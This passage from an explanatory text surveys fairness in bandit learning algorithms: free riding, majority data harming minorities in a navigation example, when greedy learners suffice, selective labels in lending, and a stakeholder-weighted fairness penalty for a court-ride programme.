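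Free riding is harder when people want different things. In an example from Jung and colleagues, diners choosing restaurants differ in how much they care about features such as noise and vegetarian dishes. A free rider has to know the other diners' preferences and experiences, and the free rider's own preferences must be a combination of theirs with fairly small weights. For example, someone who cares only about vegetarian dishes learns nothing from diners who ignore them.

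If everyone waits for others to explore, nobody learns. *Competitive Multi-armed Bandit Games for Resource Sharing* (2025) uses private recommendations and side payments to address selfish players. When several players want the same option, the algorithm recommends it to the player who estimates its value highest, charges that player a fee, and recommends unused options to the others. With four players, the fee is three-quarters of the estimated reward, which leaves the player a quarter, the same share as in an equal four-way split.

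*Fair Algorithms with Probing for Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits* (2025) proposes a method that tests selected options before assigning any, then uses the Nash product to divide them among the parties. The method would suit a decision-maker that can test an option without imposing it on anyone, which a lender can't do.

### When a majority's data harm a minority

In the clinic, pooling data never leaves either group worse off in the long run. But over a limited period, a larger group's data can make an algorithm serve a smaller group worse. *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2018) shows this with a navigation service that doesn't know which of two bridges is better.

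The majority makes up 95% of users and can reach only the top bridge. Among the minority, 95% can reach only the bottom bridge, and the remaining 5% can use either. Only one user in 400 therefore has a choice. Suppose the top bridge is slightly better. If the service has only minority users, most of its data comes from the bottom bridge. A version of UCB then correctly favours the top bridge, because it has less data there. When the majority joins, most of the data comes from the top bridge, and the algorithm sends users who have a choice to the bottom bridge, which is worse.

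Raghavan and colleagues set the difference between the bridges at 1/√T, where T is the number of users. They prove that the minority's regret stays below a constant when the majority is absent but grows in proportion to √T when it is present. If the bottom bridge is better, the results are reversed. No algorithm can guarantee the better of the two results in both cases, because the data can't reliably show which bridge is better.

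The absolute harm in the example is small. With a million users, the bridges differ by 0.001 in average reward, and 2,500 users have a choice of bridge. If the reward is arriving on time, sending all 2,500 over the worse bridge makes 2.5 more of them late on average. The example also doesn't show that majority data harm minorities on average. If each bridge is equally likely to be the better one, the majority's presence is as likely to help the minority as to hurt it.

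Baek and Farias object that the example depends on a fixed horizon T. The difference between the bridges shrinks as T grows, so each longer horizon is a new and harder problem. If the difference stays fixed while the number of users grows, users without a choice eventually supply enough data on both bridges. The majority's presence can then only help in the long run, because its trips provide data on the top bridge that the minority would otherwise have to collect.

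Their objection is correct about the limit, but the early harm can last a long time. Suppose 50% of trips over the top bridge and 49% over the bottom one arrive on time. With the usual UCB formula, the algorithm would favour the bottom bridge until about 800,000 people had used the service. By then, it would have sent roughly 2,000 people the wrong way. Baek and Farias count this as negligible because it doesn't grow with log T, but it may still matter to the people who use the service during that period.

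### When a greedy learner is enough

A greedy learner always takes the action that currently looks best, so it never gives one user an action that looks worse in order to learn something that might help later users. In the worst case, it stops choosing a good option after a few bad results and never tries it again. Raghavan and colleagues show that a greedy learner can learn almost as well as any other algorithm if its data are diverse enough.

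Their diversity condition applies when each option is described by features and its expected reward is a weighted sum of those features. The weights are unknown but the same for everyone. Each feature of each available option must include a small independent random variation, with standard deviation ρ. The features then vary enough to reveal all the weights, even if the learner keeps choosing similar options.

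In the bridge example, a trip over the top bridge has features (1, 0), so it gives no information about the bottom bridge. With random variation, the features might be (1.04, −0.08), so the result also depends slightly on the second weight. If ρ is 0.1, about 100 such trips give as much information about that weight as one trip over the bottom bridge.

A news site could come close to meeting the condition. Suppose its algorithm wrongly predicts that readers will like longer articles less. Articles also vary in how recent they are and how closely they match each reader's interests, so some fairly long ones will still rank highest, and readers' clicks on them will correct the error. The site doesn't have to show anyone an article that the algorithm predicts they will dislike.

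The proof compares the greedy learner with any other algorithm. Once a batch of results covers every direction in which features can vary, the learner can combine those results to reproduce what the other algorithm would have observed. For example, if one option's features are halfway between those of two options the learner has tried, it can average their rewards and add the right amount of noise. The greedy learner therefore has at least as much information as a slowed-down version of the other algorithm.

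This also nearly removes the harm to minorities. Averaged over the possible weights, the minority's regret under the greedy learner is at most

Y × R_min + a term of order √d/ρ²,

ignoring logarithms in the second term. R_min is the lower of the minority's regrets when any chosen algorithm runs with and without the majority, and d is the number of features. Y is the number of users in each batch, which must be at least 1/ρ² times a logarithmic factor. "Nearly" can therefore hide a large constant. If ρ is 0.1, Y is at least about 100 before the logarithms, and if ρ is 0.01, it is at least about 10,000.

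Selective labels break the diversity condition, because a refusal has the same features every time and reveals no outcome. In the earlier example, a bank breaks even at a 75% repayment rate and wrongly rejects applicants with short credit histories. If the bank is greedy and thinks that 50% of them would repay, it learns nothing about them while its estimate for each one stays below 75%, however much the applicants differ.

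Variation can help only if it pushes some applicants over the cutoff. If differences in income and other features give the bank's estimates a standard deviation of 10 percentage points around 50%, it approves about 6 in 1,000 applicants and can begin to correct its mistake. If the standard deviation is 5 points, it approves about one in 3.5 million, so in practice it has to explore deliberately, with the legal risks that randomised lending can bring.

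### Asking people which trade-offs they prefer

Nash's conditions are one way to decide how to share burdens and benefits. In *Learning to Be Fair*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2024) instead propose asking stakeholders which trade-offs they would accept. Their example is a hypothetical programme that gives free rides to court to people who could be jailed for missing a hearing.

A programme that offers clients rides to court gets more people there per dollar if it favours those who live nearby, but some groups may live farther away than others. Using data from the public defender's office in Santa Clara County, California, the researchers estimated how such a programme would spend $50,000 a year, assuming that everyone offered a ride would attend. If its only goal were to maximise attendance, it would spend an average of $6.86 per White client and $4.54 per Vietnamese client.

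They then surveyed 297 Americans about a fictional county where Black clients lived further from court than White clients. Most respondents would accept somewhat lower court attendance in exchange for more spending on Black clients. Preferences varied widely among both Democrats and Republicans, but the two parties' averages were similar. Respondents were members of the public, so the survey doesn't show what people facing court dates would choose.

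Chohlas-Wood and colleagues turn such preferences into a score for each policy. In the ride programme, it is

average attendance − λ × Σ |average spending on group g − average spending overall|,

where the sum runs over the groups. The larger λ is, the more attendance the programme will give up to equalise spending. The best policy within the budget is the solution to a linear program whose variables are the probabilities that each type of client gets each kind of help.

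A contextual bandit learns how much each kind of help raises attendance. After each client, it updates its estimates, solves the linear program again and uses the new policy for the next client. One version uses upper confidence bounds (UCB), and another uses Thompson sampling, which draws estimates at random from the range that the data support.

Adding the fairness penalty doesn't increase the number of observations their theorems require. The programme can calculate the spending gap from the cost of each ride, before it sees any outcomes. Because of selective labels, a lender can't do the same for equality of opportunity.

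The researchers tested the method in 2,000 simulations, each with 1,000 clients and a $5,000 budget. Clients could get a ride, a transit voucher or no help. Thompson sampling and UCB had much less regret during learning than assigning help at random. Random assignment for the whole period could still produce a nearly optimal final policy, but it gave less useful help along the way. Stopping random assignment early reduced that loss but produced worse final policies.

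With no penalty for unequal spending, UCB spent $3.36 less per Vietnamese client than the $5 average. A mild penalty reduced this shortfall by about a third, to $2.21.

In further simulations, the researchers varied how many clients received costly help during a random trial. In one version, 96% received none. Spending less hardly affected the final policy's quality, but clients benefited less during the trial. An agency could therefore save money by testing rides on very few people, leaving the first 1,000 clients worse off. The penalty on unequal spending wouldn't prevent this, because it compares racial groups, not earlier and later clients.
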